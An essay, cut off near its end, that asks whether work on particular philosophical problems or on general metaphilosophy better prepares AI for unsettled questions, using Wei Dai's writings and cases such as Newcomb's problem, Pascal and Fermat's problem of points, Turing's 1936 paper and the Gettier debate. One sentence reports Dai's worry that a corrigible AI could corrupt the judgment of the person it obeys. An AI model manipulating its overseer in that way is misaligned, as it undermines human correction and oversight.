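# Can work on particular philosophical problems teach AI to do philosophy well?

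## Two ways to prepare AI for philosophical questions

Philosophical competence is the ability to notice, reason about and make progress on questions that have no established method. Researchers concerned with the long-term safety of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to give machines this ability. Some favour a problem-first approach, and work on particular philosophical problems to draw general lessons from them. Others favour a capacity-first approach, and want to work directly on what makes a person or an AI good at philosophy in general. The disagreement matters in practice because an advanced AI system may have to act on a philosophical question before anyone has answered it.

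A business negotiation could raise such a question. Suppose two AI systems, one acting for the buyer and one for the seller, are dividing $100 million in gains from a deal. The seller's system has studied the buyer's system closely enough to predict its replies, and has irrevocably committed to walk away unless the seller gets $90 million. The buyer's system can now accept $10 million or get nothing. Judged only by its consequences from this point on, accepting is better. But the seller's system made its commitment only because it predicted acceptance. If the buyer's system had been the kind that refuses such offers, the seller's system would have foreseen the refusal and probably proposed something fairer. The buyer's system cannot learn from market data which of these considerations should govern. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about a simpler relative of the case, Newcomb's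 problem, in which a person can take a closed box alone or also take $1,000 lying in plain view, and a reliable predictor has put $1 million in the box only if it foresaw that the person would leave the $1,000 behind.

Newcomb's problem is a subproblem, meaning a bounded philosophical problem that people can take on separately from the rest of philosophy. It belongs to decision theory, the theory of which choice is rational, given an agent's beliefs and aims. The same negotiator could run into several other unsettled subjects:

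- Anthropics is reasoning about evidence that depends on one's own existence or on which of several observers one is. If developers run a thousand simulated negotiations for every real one, each copy of the buyer's system has to ask how likely it is that its own negotiation is real.
- Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that logic already fixes but that one has not yet computed. The buyer's system might hold the complete code of its opponent, which determines what the opponent will do, and lack the time to work through it.
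- Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, as distinct from uncertainty about empirical facts. The system might know exactly how many animals a farming contract affects and have no settled view of how much their suffering counts.
- An ontological shift is a change in an agent's model of the world after which the terms that define its goals may refer to nothing. A system told to respect people's free will would face one if its improved model of the brain contained nothing that answered to the phrase.

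### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currencies, has been making the case that such questions matter for AI since the early days of the field. Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) starts from the premise that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions, and that people find these questions hard. It then lists the ways in which things could nevertheless go well:

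- People settle every philosophical question that matters before they build the AI, and write the answers into its code.
- People solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and what counts as doing it well. They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they now understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI.
- People program the AI to learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or to consult simulations of humans.
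- Humanity agrees to halt technological progress some time after AI arrives but before it settles space, and spends thousands or even millions of years on a "long reflection".
- Developers make AI systems corrigible, so that they accept their users' correction. Enough users care about philosophy for the systems to protect them until they find the answers, and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

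Dai himself thought of advance solutions, metaphilosophy and learning from humans. Others added the long reflection and corrigibility, which made him slightly more optimistic. He still concludes that something would probably go wrong on any of these paths because developers compete, coordination is difficult and humans have weaknesses, so AI developers face a harder task than it seems.

Dai's earlier essay *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013) argues that an AI that shapes the whole future would need nearly all of philosophy to make that future good. It has to know which states of the world are valuable, which is a question for moral philosophy, and moral philosophy depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. The AI also needs decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics to avoid repeating the same mistakes indefinitely.

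One reader of the 2019 argument asked at this point whether a pretty good future, rather than the best possible one, really depends on so much. Dai allowed a significant chance that it does not and that people could get lucky, but thought it unwise to count on luck. Another reader, with a background in physics, observed that quantum electrodynamics became the most precise theory in physics even though its mathematics is still inconsistent. He suspected that work on AI could also succeed with its deepest puzzles unresolved. That may be right, but physicists could check quantum electrodynamics against experiment, and much of the dispute between the problem-first and capacity-first approaches is about what to do without such a check.

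Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, put the most weight on corrigibility. He argued that if people can make progress on metaphilosophy now, they should find it easier with a corrigible AI to help them. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time they build human-level AI, the AI will probably be of little help there, while it speeds up technology everywhere else. He also feared that a corrigible AI could corrupt the judgment of the person it obeys, even by asking questions. Shah guessed that the gap between technical and philosophical ability might shrink, since humans can barely do philosophy and machines have more room to improve, though he called these intuitions "extremely fragile and probably wrong". Dai pointed to the market, which pays for technical ability, but neither had data.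 When Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed Dai for its podcast in June 2026, it was still an open question on the agenda whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

### Black boxes and white boxes

Metaphilosophy is an established academic subject. Its central questions, according to PhilPapers, a bibliographic database for philosophers, are whether philosophy seeks objective truths about the world or an understanding of words and concepts, and how anyone can gain philosophical knowledge from an armchair. Dai wants something more like an engineering specification. His 2013 essay distinguishes two designs for an AI that does its own philosophy.

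A black-box metaphilosophical AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to solve philosophical problems, without its builders understanding what "doing philosophy" consists of. For example, it might run detailed simulations of philosophers and act on their conclusions. A white-box metaphilosophical AI uses a method that its builders understand well enough to write as an algorithm. Dai contrasts both with a "normative" AI, whose builders code in finished answers and so would have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might meet.

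Dai objected to the black box because people have trouble testing and repairing what they do not understand. Some versions also need enormous computing power before the simulated philosophers can start work, so the AI would have to become very powerful before it became philosophically competent, with nothing to guarantee good behaviour in between. A commenter replied that the box need contain only people, whom others could test in ordinary ways once brain simulation exists, and that the AI would only have to care about the box's conclusions. Dai answered that cruder AI modelled on the brain would probably arrive before faithful brain simulations.

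He thought the white box was perhaps the most promising design, but he had no plan for building it. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* is one attempt at part of such a plan. It treats philosophy as the study of confusing questions, tries to specify the reasoning involved, and considers how to automate it. Many designs would fall between the white box and the black box, with builders who partly understand philosophical reasoning and leave the AI to learn the rest from people. A language model trained on philosophers' writings is close to a black box, since its developers give it examples of philosophy without specifying what makes them good.

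### The case for starting with particular problems

The problem-first approach has an obvious advantage for anyone starting to write that specification, because it gives them something concrete to do first. Newcomb's problem, for example, has stated payoffs and few options, so a researcher can propose a rule, work out what it recommends, and see within an hour whether the recommendation is absurd.

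Dai, despite his interest in metaphilosophy, has given one of the better arguments for this way of working. In a 2019 online exchange, he said that decision theory seemed more tractable and less prone to endless argument between rival camps than other philosophical problems relevant to AI, such as how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or a bad experience. He reasoned that a single decision theory has to solve many problems at once, which makes real progress easier to detect. A rule adjusted to give the right answer in the negotiation above may give a ridiculous answer in a case about memory loss or copying, and whoever proposed it then has to start again. Dai's own proposal, updateless decision theory (UDT), grew out of a list of such puzzles. He acknowledged that the lack of clear progress in decision theory in recent years could count as evidence against him.

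Particular problems also attract people, and Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) partly records how few of them follow when the questions become more general. Dai became interested in probability theory at about 20, which led him into anthropics, then in decision theory at about 25 and metaphilosophy at about 35. He estimates that at each step, 90 to 99 percent of the people who had shared his interests did not follow. He describes four acquaintances in AI safety who have at least considered metaphilosophy. One expects simulated humans to take care of philosophy after AI arrives, one has an unpublished idea but no time to write it up, one thinks about metaphilosophy in the background of other work, and one considers it important but is better suited to something else. These cases fit his complaint that almost nobody works on the problem, though they are only four anecdotes.

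His reports on his own progress support the same conclusion. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai was hopeful because so little serious work had been done on metaphilosophy that easy discoveries might be waiting. By 2013 he thought the lack of visible progress gave little reason for optimism, though he noted that too few people had tried for anyone to call the problem superhumanly hard. In 2023 he wrote that he was not making much progress alone. Thirteen years of part-time effort by a handful of people is weak evidence that the problem cannot be solved, but it does suggest that the early discoveries were not as easy as he had hoped.

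Connor Leahy, a founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, replied to the 2023 essay that the concept of metaphilosophy is "hopelessly broad" because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives at it by definition. He wrote that a category that contains everything is usually a sign of confusion. He added that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Physicists build particle accelerators to get evidence, and he argued that philosophers need something equivalent. He also doubted that a correct metaphilosophy exists, and Dai said he too had considered that there might not be one.

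The complaint about breadth is a reasonable objection to telling a researcher to "solve metaphilosophy", but it is a weaker objection to the smaller tasks into which Dai has since divided the subject. Before anyone tries to formalise all of philosophy, researchers could look for a feature that all philosophical problems share, find explicit methods for certain kinds of problem, or formalise one part of philosophy. The second of these tasks is very close to what a problem-first researcher hopes to do.

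Leahy's demand for feedback, however, only partly supports the problem-first approach. He had in mind the feedback that comes from founding companies and building institutions. Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify and who had done it successfully. Leahy said that acting in the world had clarified a great deal for him, from practical decision-making to his own values, but he gave no example of a standing philosophical problem that anyone had settled this way. He might well reject the kind of feedback that a puzzle like Newcomb's problem provides, which comes from testing a theory against other puzzles and people's intuitions.

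### The case for starting with the capacity

The same 2019 exchange contains the most compact version of the capacity-first argument. Dai had said that he did not expect human researchers to solve decision theory so definitively that nobody would need to worry whether an AI could find and fix flaws in its own decision theory. A critic objected that the two goals were not really different, because an AI that can repair its decision theory would amount to a solution of decision theory. Dai agreed but said that the general route was still easier, just as someone who needs to factor a large number does better to look for a factoring algorithm than to factor the number by hand.

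Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) illustrates the analogy with historical examples. Philosophy is slow, so it makes sense to use it on questions whose answers help us answer many others faster. Philosophers once tried to answer scientific questions one by one, but they did better when they worked out how science should proceed. Similarly, they developed logic instead of settling individual mathematical problems, and decision theory instead of settling individual decisions. Metaphilosophy would apply the same approach to philosophy.

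The critic then asked how people could trust an AI to remove flaws from its decision theory if they cannot verify that the theory is free of them. Dai replied that nobody has a formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and that any proposed definition might itself be flawed. Researchers could search for years and still not rule out a flaw they had missed. The same worry applies to metaphilosophy, but he guessed that it matters less there, because correct metaphilosophy may have a larger "basin of attraction". In the study of dynamical systems, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the same end state, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the lowest point. An AI that starts with a roughly right way of doing philosophy might notice and correct its errors until its method is fully right.

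The negotiation shows why a decision theory might lack this property. Suppose the buyer's system holds that a rational agent considers only the future effects of its choice. It accepts the $10 million, reviews the decision by that standard, and finds nothing to correct. A system that was good at philosophy could ask whether the standard was sound. Dai concluded from this that it could be dangerous to put superhuman amounts of computing power behind any particular decision theory before putting that power into philosophy.

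### Does philosophy resemble factoring?

To factor 8,051 by hand, one could try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would not succeed until 83. Pierre de Fermat described a quicker method in the 1640s. Look for a square slightly larger than the number, such that the difference is itself a square. Since 90² is 8,100, which exceeds 8,051 by 49, or 7²,

8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

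The method applies to every odd number, although it is slow on many of them. Whoever distrusts it can multiply 83 by 97.

Dai's analogy depends on being able to check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors. Because anyone can do this, people can compare two algorithms, discard the one that produces errors and rely on the other for numbers they have never tried. Philosophy has no such check, as Dai himself says in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. A proof settles a dispute in mathematics, but in philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument after which everyone can stop. He compares philosophy to a machine that may revise its output at any time, so observers cannot tell whether it has already reached the right answer.

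Checking a philosophical argument is more like checking a chess move than checking a factorization. To check that a move is the best one available, a player has to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on, which is as much work as finding the move. Checking that an argument survives all possible objections requires the same kind of search through objections and replies.

Factoring may also differ from ethics in a deeper way. In July 2026 readers of Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) returned to factoring as a model of how people work out what they value. One described a person who spends a century factoring a 617-digit number by the best procedure they know and finds only the factors 2 and 7. The person then learns of another factor from an outsider, and later, under hypnosis, comes to believe that the factorisation is 2 × 2. Even the best procedure someone can think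 of may miss crucial information, and it has to distinguish helpful information from harmful. Another reader replied that a number's factors don't depend on the procedure anyone uses, whereas on some views of ethics being the outcome of careful reflection is what makes an answer right. If those views are correct, a better algorithm for ethics cannot mean one that reaches the right answer more often.

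*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, describes ways to prepare AI for philosophical questions whose answers can't be checked. In one, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several AI systems with different "epistemic constitutions", which might give different weight to intuition, simplicity or fit with the data. They would see which system did best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask that system the uncheckable ones. Another proposal relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those systems would grade the next generation, and so on.

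Bentham's Bulldog points out where each could fail. Good reasoning about checkable questions may consist mostly of finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. And an ideal follower of Kant may reason as well as an ideal utilitarian, so graders who reward skill would never lead them to agree. The essay puts the chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60 percent, and reports no trial of either scheme. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the essay's author on a Forethought podcast, doubted that AI systems can grade one another as reliably as the ladder requires.

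So the analogy gives people a reason to look for general methods, but no assurance that they would recognise a good one. It also leaves open whether they should look by working on particular problems. Fermat explained his method by factoring one particular number, 2,027,651,281. Dai allowed for this when he drew the analogy. He said the general route is easier, except to the extent that work on particular problems improves one's general understanding. Much of the dispute is about how much it does.

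### Does philosophy correct itself?

Dai introduced the claim about basins of attraction as a guess, which he supported with a contrast. It seemed clear to him that the decision theory people actually use would not lead them to the correct one, whereas their way of doing philosophy plausibly would lead them to correct metaphilosophy. The only evidence for the claim about philosophy is the record of human thought.

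Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, replied to Dai's 2026 essay that humanity has made great progress over three thousand years, often in terrible conditions and with very few people free to think. He argued that the process should succeed if it has enough time and the traps where it could get stuck are removed. Dai rests his own hopes on the same history, but he writes that people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress. People judge moral and philosophical progress by the standards they hold now, so any process that ended in their present views would look like progress to them.

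Even if the progress is real, it may not come from a feature of human reasoning that an AI could share. One reader of the essay credited technology, which has made decent behaviour easier and put public figures under constant observation. Another credited the large number of people involved, who have different blind spots and point out one another's mistakes. On that account, societies correct mistakes that individual thinkers often would not. A million copies of one AI model would then lack this source of correction, because they would all have the same blind spots.

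By 2026 Dai was also using the image of the basin as a warning. His essay says people are unfit to oversee powerful AI because they are bad at philosophy, unaware of how bad they are, and easily misled by plausible arguments. In his exchange with Ord he said that nothing seems to ensure that the early stages of a long reflection would stay on course, and that humanity could settle into a basin that leads to the wrong destination. If there are many basins, a process that steadily improves by its own standards may only be moving deeper into one of them. Bentham's Bulldog raises the related possibility that reflection makes beliefs more consistent without correcting mistaken starting points.

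A commenter on Dai's 2023 essay compared improvement in philosophy to building compilers, the programs that translate code into a form machines can run. Programmers use an early compiler to produce a better one, and people could likewise use a rough theory of good reasoning to develop a less rough one. The comparison shows that the starting point need not be perfect. But programmers test each new compiler by running what it produces, and even then, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained in 1984, a compiler can pass a hidden flaw on to every successor it builds.

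Convergence would be better evidence than history. If reasoners who started from very different assumptions kept reaching the same conclusions, a large basin would be a natural explanation. In 2019, a commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed a similar test, which was to build a series of improving models of philosophical reasoning and check whether they keep agreeing with one another and with protected groups of human thinkers. Dai objected that the models might all fail on some class of problems that nobody had thought to test. Models might also agree only because they learned from the same human writings. For now, self-correction is a reasonable hope supported by one ambiguous historical case, which is too little evidence to justify not working on particular problems.

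### Three questions for each case

General arguments do not settle which approach is better, so the remaining evidence is past work on particular problems. Three questions about each piece of work bear on the choice between the two approaches.

*Was the problem settled?* A proof settles a problem, and so does an answer that people who once disagreed now accept for shared reasons. Sometimes researchers do something useful without settling the problem, such as showing that the question was ambiguous or replacing it with one they can answer. If even bounded problems stay open after decades of work, supporters of the problem-first approach can no longer claim that it produces visible progress.

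*Did the method carry over?* A method or insight from one problem is a general lesson if somebody applied it to another problem, without having to reinvent it, and got further than they would have otherwise. A resemblance noticed only afterwards is not enough. If lessons do carry over, Dai's exception would be a large one. If each problem needed its own new idea, it would make more sense to study where new ideas come from, as the capacity-first approach recommends.

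Giving the method to an AI with a white-box design would mean writing it down so that a machine can follow it, including how to judge when it applies. With a black-box design, it would mean supplying examples from which the AI can learn the method, and having some way to tell whether the AI has learned the method or only the answers.

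## When solving one problem produced a general method

Probability theory grew out of a question about an unfinished gambling game, and the theory of computation out of a question about proofs in logic. In both cases, a few people working on one narrow problem produced a method that was soon used on very different problems. Philosophers have put much more work into defining knowledge since 1963 but still have no agreed definition.

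### The interrupted game

Two gamblers each stake 32 pistoles (gold coins) on a series of fair rounds. The first to win three rounds takes all 64. They have to stop when the score is 2 to 1. How should they divide the money?

The Italian mathematician Luca Pacioli discussed problems of this kind in 1494 and divided the stakes in proportion to the rounds each player had already won, which here would give the leader 42⅔ pistoles. Niccolò Tartaglia objected in 1556 that under this rule a player who led 1 to 0 in a very long game would take everything. He offered his own rule, but he thought the question was more for judges than for mathematicians, and that people could go to court over any answer. At that point the problem looked like many philosophical questions, because people disagreed about what fairness required and nobody had a method for finding out.

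The Chevalier de Méré, a gambler, put the problem to Blaise Pascal in Paris. Pascal and Fermat, who was in Toulouse, settled it within a few months in 1654, in letters translated as *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*. Pascal asked what would happen if the gamblers played one more round. If the leader won it, he would get all 64 pistoles. If he lost, the score would be 2 to 2 and each player would be entitled to 32. So the leader is sure of 32 pistoles, and the players have equal chances of getting the other 32. They should split those evenly, which gives the leader 32 + 16 = 48 and his opponent 16.

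Pascal then used this answer to get the next one. At 2 to 0, the leader will have either 64 pistoles or a position worth 48, so he should take 56. At 1 to 0 he will have either a position worth 56 or a tied game worth 32, so he should take 44. In modern notation, the value of any position to a player is

V = ½ × (value after winning the next round) + ½ × (value after losing it).

Fermat used a different method. At 1 to 0, the leader needs two more wins and his opponent needs three, so four more rounds are certain to decide the game. Of the 16 ways those rounds can turn out, the leader wins in 11 and his opponent in 5. The leader should therefore get eleven sixteenths of the 64, which is 44, the same as Pascal's figure. Pascal was delighted, and wrote that "the truth is the same at Toulouse and at Paris".

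The mathematician Gilles de Roberval objected to Fermat's counting four rounds, since the game might end after two or three. Pascal answered that a player who has already won loses nothing by agreeing to play on, because the extra rounds cannot change who gets the money. The real game and the imaginary longer one are therefore worth the same to both players, so a division of the money that is fair in the longer game is also fair in the real one.

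Pascal then thought he had found a case in which Fermat's method failed. Three players are competing, and the first needs one more win while the others need two each. The game will end within three more rounds, which can turn out in 27 ways. If the first player wins the first of these rounds and the third player wins the next two, both reach their targets. Pascal assumed that Fermat would have them share the stake in such cases, giving a division of 16, 5½ and 5½, whereas his own method gave 17, 5 and 5. Fermat replied that the order of the rounds matters, because once the first player has won, later rounds don't count. He too got 17, 5 and 5, and he showed that imagining four rounds instead of three gives the same proportions, 51, 15 and 15. Pascal accepted this on 27 October, about two months after raising the objection.

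### From fair shares to expected value

Nothing in Pascal's reasoning depends on gambling. Wherever someone can list the possible outcomes and put a probability on each, the same calculation gives an expected value:

E = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

where each v is what an outcome is worth and each p is its probability. Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch mathematician, made this the basis of a short textbook on games of chance in 1657. In 1671 Johan de Witt, the leading statesman of the Dutch Republic, used Huygens's principles to price life annuities, with deaths in place of lost rounds. De Witt did not have to invent the method afresh, so this is a general lesson in the full sense. Decision theorists still start from the same formula.

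With a few lines of code, a computer can also work backwards through any game of this kind. People took longer to learn when to use the formula. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with every additional toss. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected value (½ × 1, ¼ × 2, ⅛ × 4 and so on), so the total is infinite. An AI that had only Pascal's rule would therefore pay a fortune to play, which no sensible person would do. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should count what the money is worth to them instead of the money itself, since a ducat matters less to someone who is already rich.

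### A definition of mechanical procedure

The mathematician David Hilbert wanted a procedure that could take any formula in a standard system of logic and determine whether it was provable. Logicians call this the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*. If somebody had found such a procedure, other mathematicians would have recognised it as one without a definition of the word. But proving that there is none means ruling out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of, and that requires an exact account of what a procedure is.

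Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, developed his account of computation by thinking about a person calculating with pencil and paper. The paper can be treated as a long tape of squares. The person can use only a limited number of different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. Turing argued that the same holds for the person's states of mind. The person can take in only a few squares at a glance, which Turing illustrated by inviting readers to tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting. Their next step depends on their state of mind and the symbols in view, and in that step they can change only one symbol or shift their attention a short distance. A finite table can therefore specify everything the person does, and a simple machine can follow the table.

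Turing had another version for readers who distrusted talk of states of mind. In it, the person takes a break after every step and leaves a note explaining how to continue, so the notes replace the states of mind.

The proof that Hilbert's procedure is impossible uses the fact that these tables are finite, so all possible machines can be put in a numbered list. Some of them go on printing digits forever and others get stuck. Suppose one machine could sort the first kind from the second. Turing used it to design another machine, which goes down the list and copies the first digit of the first machine that never gets stuck, the second digit of the second, and so on. The copying machine never gets stuck either, so it must itself be on the list, say as the 500th machine that never gets stuck. To print its 500th digit, it then has to work out its own 500th digit, which means following the same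 instruction again, without end. So it does get stuck, which is a contradiction, and therefore no machine can do the sorting.

Turing next showed that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0. He then constructed, for each machine, a formula that is provable exactly when that machine ever prints a 0. Hilbert's procedure could therefore be used to determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which no machine can do, so the procedure does not exist.

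The definition soon mattered more than the answer. On the way to the answer, Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other machine once that machine's table is on its tape. General-purpose computers work on this principle. Mathematicians later showed that other famous problems have no mechanical solution, including Hilbert's tenth problem, which was to find a way to tell whether an equation has whole-number solutions. Computer scientists used Turing's machines to measure how many steps a task needs. Dai's image of philosophy as a machine that may revise its output at any time is a variation on those machines.

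The definition is the part of this work closest to philosophy, and Turing could not prove it correct. He wrote that all arguments for it were bound to be "appeals to intuition". But the American logician Alonzo Church had just published a very different definition of calculability, and Turing outlined a proof that the two cover exactly the same cases. Kurt Gödel, who had doubted Church's definition, accepted Turing's. Nobody has since produced a procedure that people agree is mechanical but that a Turing machine cannot carry out.

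Turing defined what it means to give a machine a method, but he left no comparable method for finding such definitions. A student can learn from his paper how to prove a problem undecidable, but will find it harder to learn how to recognize that a vague word like "procedure" needs an analysis, or where to look for one. Supporters of the capacity-first approach could fairly say that this second skill mattered most.

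### Repairing "justified true belief"

Philosophers who ask what knowledge is want exact conditions for an everyday concept, as Turing did. One proposal is that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. Gettier argued against this proposal with two short imagined cases in his three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963).

In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge.

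The obvious repair was to add a fourth condition. Michael Clark proposed, also in 1963, that knowledge must not rest on a false premise, such as Smith's belief that Jones would get the job. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that the fact must cause the belief, which excludes Smith's case because the coins in his own pocket had no effect on what he thought. In 1976 Goldman published an example that is a problem for both proposals. Henry is driving through a district full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts. By chance he looks at the single real barn and thinks, "That's a barn." He relies on no false premise, and the barn causes his belief. Yet many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, because he would have thought the same about any of the fakes.

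In 1969, Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that a person has knowledge only if no further truth would have destroyed their justification. This handles Smith's case, but it excludes too much. Suppose a librarian sees Tom Grabit steal a book. Unknown to her, Tom's mother has been saying that Tom was far away that day and that his twin brother was in the library. The mother is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. The librarian surely knows who took the book, although learning what the mother said would have undermined her justification. Lehrer and Paxson, who devised the case, adjusted their condition to ignore such misleading truths, and philosophers then had to say which truths are misleading.

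In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Henry's belief that he sees a barn fails this test, as it should. But Saul Kripke asked what would happen if the real barn was red and none of the fakes could be. Henry's belief that he sees a red barn would then pass, because without that barn he would have seen nothing red, while his belief that he sees a barn would still fail. On Nozick's account, Henry would know that it is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn.

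Other philosophers required that the belief could not easily have been false. Duncan Pritchard replied in 2012 with the example of a man who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the room's heating to match whatever it shows. The man is reliably right but still does not know the temperature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* includes another attempted solution, which requires evidence that excludes every possibility of error. No example like Gettier's meets that condition, but hardly anything that people ordinarily claim to know meets it either.

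### What the Gettier debate left behind

The most widely shared lesson of the debate is that a belief true by luck is not knowledge. Philosophers probably didn't need Gettier to learn this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Bertrand Russell asking in 1912 whether we ever know anything or "merely sometimes by good luck believe what is true", as though the difference were obvious. In the eighth century, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a case like Gettier's, in which a thirsty traveller sees a mirage, walks towards it, and finds real water under a rock on the same spot.

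Linda Zagzebski drew a more useful lesson in 1994 by turning the counterexamples into a recipe for making new ones. It applies to any definition of knowledge on which a false belief can meet every condition except truth. One describes a belief that meets those conditions but is false through bad luck, then adds a piece of good luck that makes it true after all. The result is a true belief that satisfies the definition but does not look like knowledge. The recipe works even against definitions nobody has proposed yet, and one could explain it to an AI in a paragraph. But it can only refute definitions, and someone still has to judge whether the person in the finished story knows.

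At least one of the repairs has also been useful in legal philosophy. Suppose 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 of them paid. The odds are slightly better than even that any given spectator got in without paying, but it would seem wrong for a court to hold a spectator liable on that basis alone. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher used a condition like Nozick's to explain why: the statistics would be the same even if this spectator had paid. Other legal philosophers dispute the explanation, but the field still gained a new way of thinking about evidence from a failed definition of knowledge.

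Philosophers agree less on even the negative result than its reputation suggests, and after sixty years of counterexamples some still accept or lean toward the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers answered. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered a question on the analysis of knowledge, 24 percent favoured justified true belief, 32 percent favoured some other analysis, and 31 percent thought that knowledge has no analysis. The last group includes followers of Timothy Williamson, who treats knowledge as a starting point for explaining other things. Some who chose justified true belief may understand "justified" so strictly that Smith's belief does not qualify.

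### Why two problems yielded and one did not

The most visible difference between the problems that produced a general method and those that didn't is a formal core, but this can't be the whole explanation. Pascal and Turing each turned a vague question into one about numbers or symbols, and could then prove things. Newcomb's problem has exact payoffs too, yet people still disagree about it. In the 2020 survey, 39 percent of those who answered would take both boxes and 31 percent only one. Having to find a new definition doesn't guarantee success either. Turing found one when he worked on Hilbert's problem, but philosophers have responded to Gettier's problem with dozens of definitions of knowledge and haven't agreed on any of them.

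A better candidate is an agreed test of success. Pascal and Fermat could compare figures, and a discrepancy of half a pistole was enough to show that one of them had misunderstood something. Fermat's confidence would have been a poor substitute, because he sounded equally sure when he was wrong. In the letter in which he correctly gave the shares as 17, 5 and 5, he also assured Pascal that the numbers 5, 17, 257, 65,537 and so on, each one more than a number obtained by repeatedly squaring 2, are always prime. Other people could check both claims, and in 1732 Leonhard Euler showed that the next number in the series, 4,294,967,297, is divisible by 641.

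People can test a definition of knowledge only against their judgments about stories like Henry's, and those judgments vary. Turing relied on intuition too, but he and Church reached their definitions of computability by different routes, and anyone could check the proof that the definitions were equivalent. Philosophers who started from causes, counterfactuals or evidence reached definitions of knowledge that disagree about whether Henry knows he is seeing a barn.

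However, nobody had this test in advance. Tartaglia saw no way to settle the division of stakes, and an answer could be checked only after Pascal and Fermat found two ways of calculating it. This supports the problem-first approach, since a problem with no agreed test when work begins may still get one later. It also makes the approach risky, because Gettier's problem would have looked at least as promising in 1963 as the problem of points did in 1556.

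### Do philosophers find methods or divide up questions?

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai claims that philosophers did best when they looked for methods instead of single answers, which he calls "meta problem solving." Hilbert's program fits this claim, since Hilbert wanted a single method for deciding all formulas. The search was very fruitful, but the method turned out to be impossible, which should worry anyone with similar hopes for philosophy.

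The problem of points fits less well. Pascal and Fermat found their method while trying to divide a particular sum of money. Similarly, Gottlob Frege devised modern logic in 1879 because ordinary language was too imprecise for the proofs about numbers he wanted to give. The history supports Dai's view that methods are worth more than single answers, but it does not show that people find methods by looking for them directly.

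One reader of Dai's essay rejected the premise, arguing that philosophers are bad at answering questions but good at asking them and at separating out a piece of a big question small enough for some other science to work on. This reader called philosophy a "problem asker and slicer" rather than a general problem solver, but added that very occasionally a philosopher also supplies the outline of a method, as Karl Popper did for science. Another reader answered that physics is largely the philosophy of matter under a different name, so its answers are philosophy's answers. A third thought Popper's contribution had itself become mathematics, since his advice about testing hypotheses now follows from probability theory. If that is right, the gambling problem of 1654 eventually helped supply a method that philosophers of science had been looking for.

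Much of this dispute is about who gets the credit. The reply also supports Dai on an important point, because the ability to narrow a question by the right amount is rare and valuable. Turing's decisive step was to replace "Is there a procedure?" with "Is there a machine of this kind?", and the rest was mathematics. If an AI could reliably make such replacements, and notice when one leaves out the part that mattered, it would have much of what this report calls philosophical competence.

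Another reader described how the problem-first approach might lead to metaphilosophy. A community of philosophers would solve many problems with technical care and notice that a few "generators" lie behind the solutions, such as ways of translating a problem into a standard form that people already know how to solve. It would then find reasons to trust these generators on problems nobody has studied. Pascal did all of this on a small scale when he reduced every score to the next round. The reader doubted there was a shortcut, since automating a skill is usually harder than having it. People walked long before they could program a robot to do so. Dai answered that people can already do philosophy, only very slowly, so they may not need to solve many more problems before they study how they do it.

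### How rarely philosophers agree

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) gives reasons to expect few such successes. He grants that philosophy makes progress, but argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than scientists have about theirs. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, which asked 30 questions, the only view with more than 80 percent support was that there is an external world and we can know about it. On 23 of the questions, the leading view had less than 60 percent.

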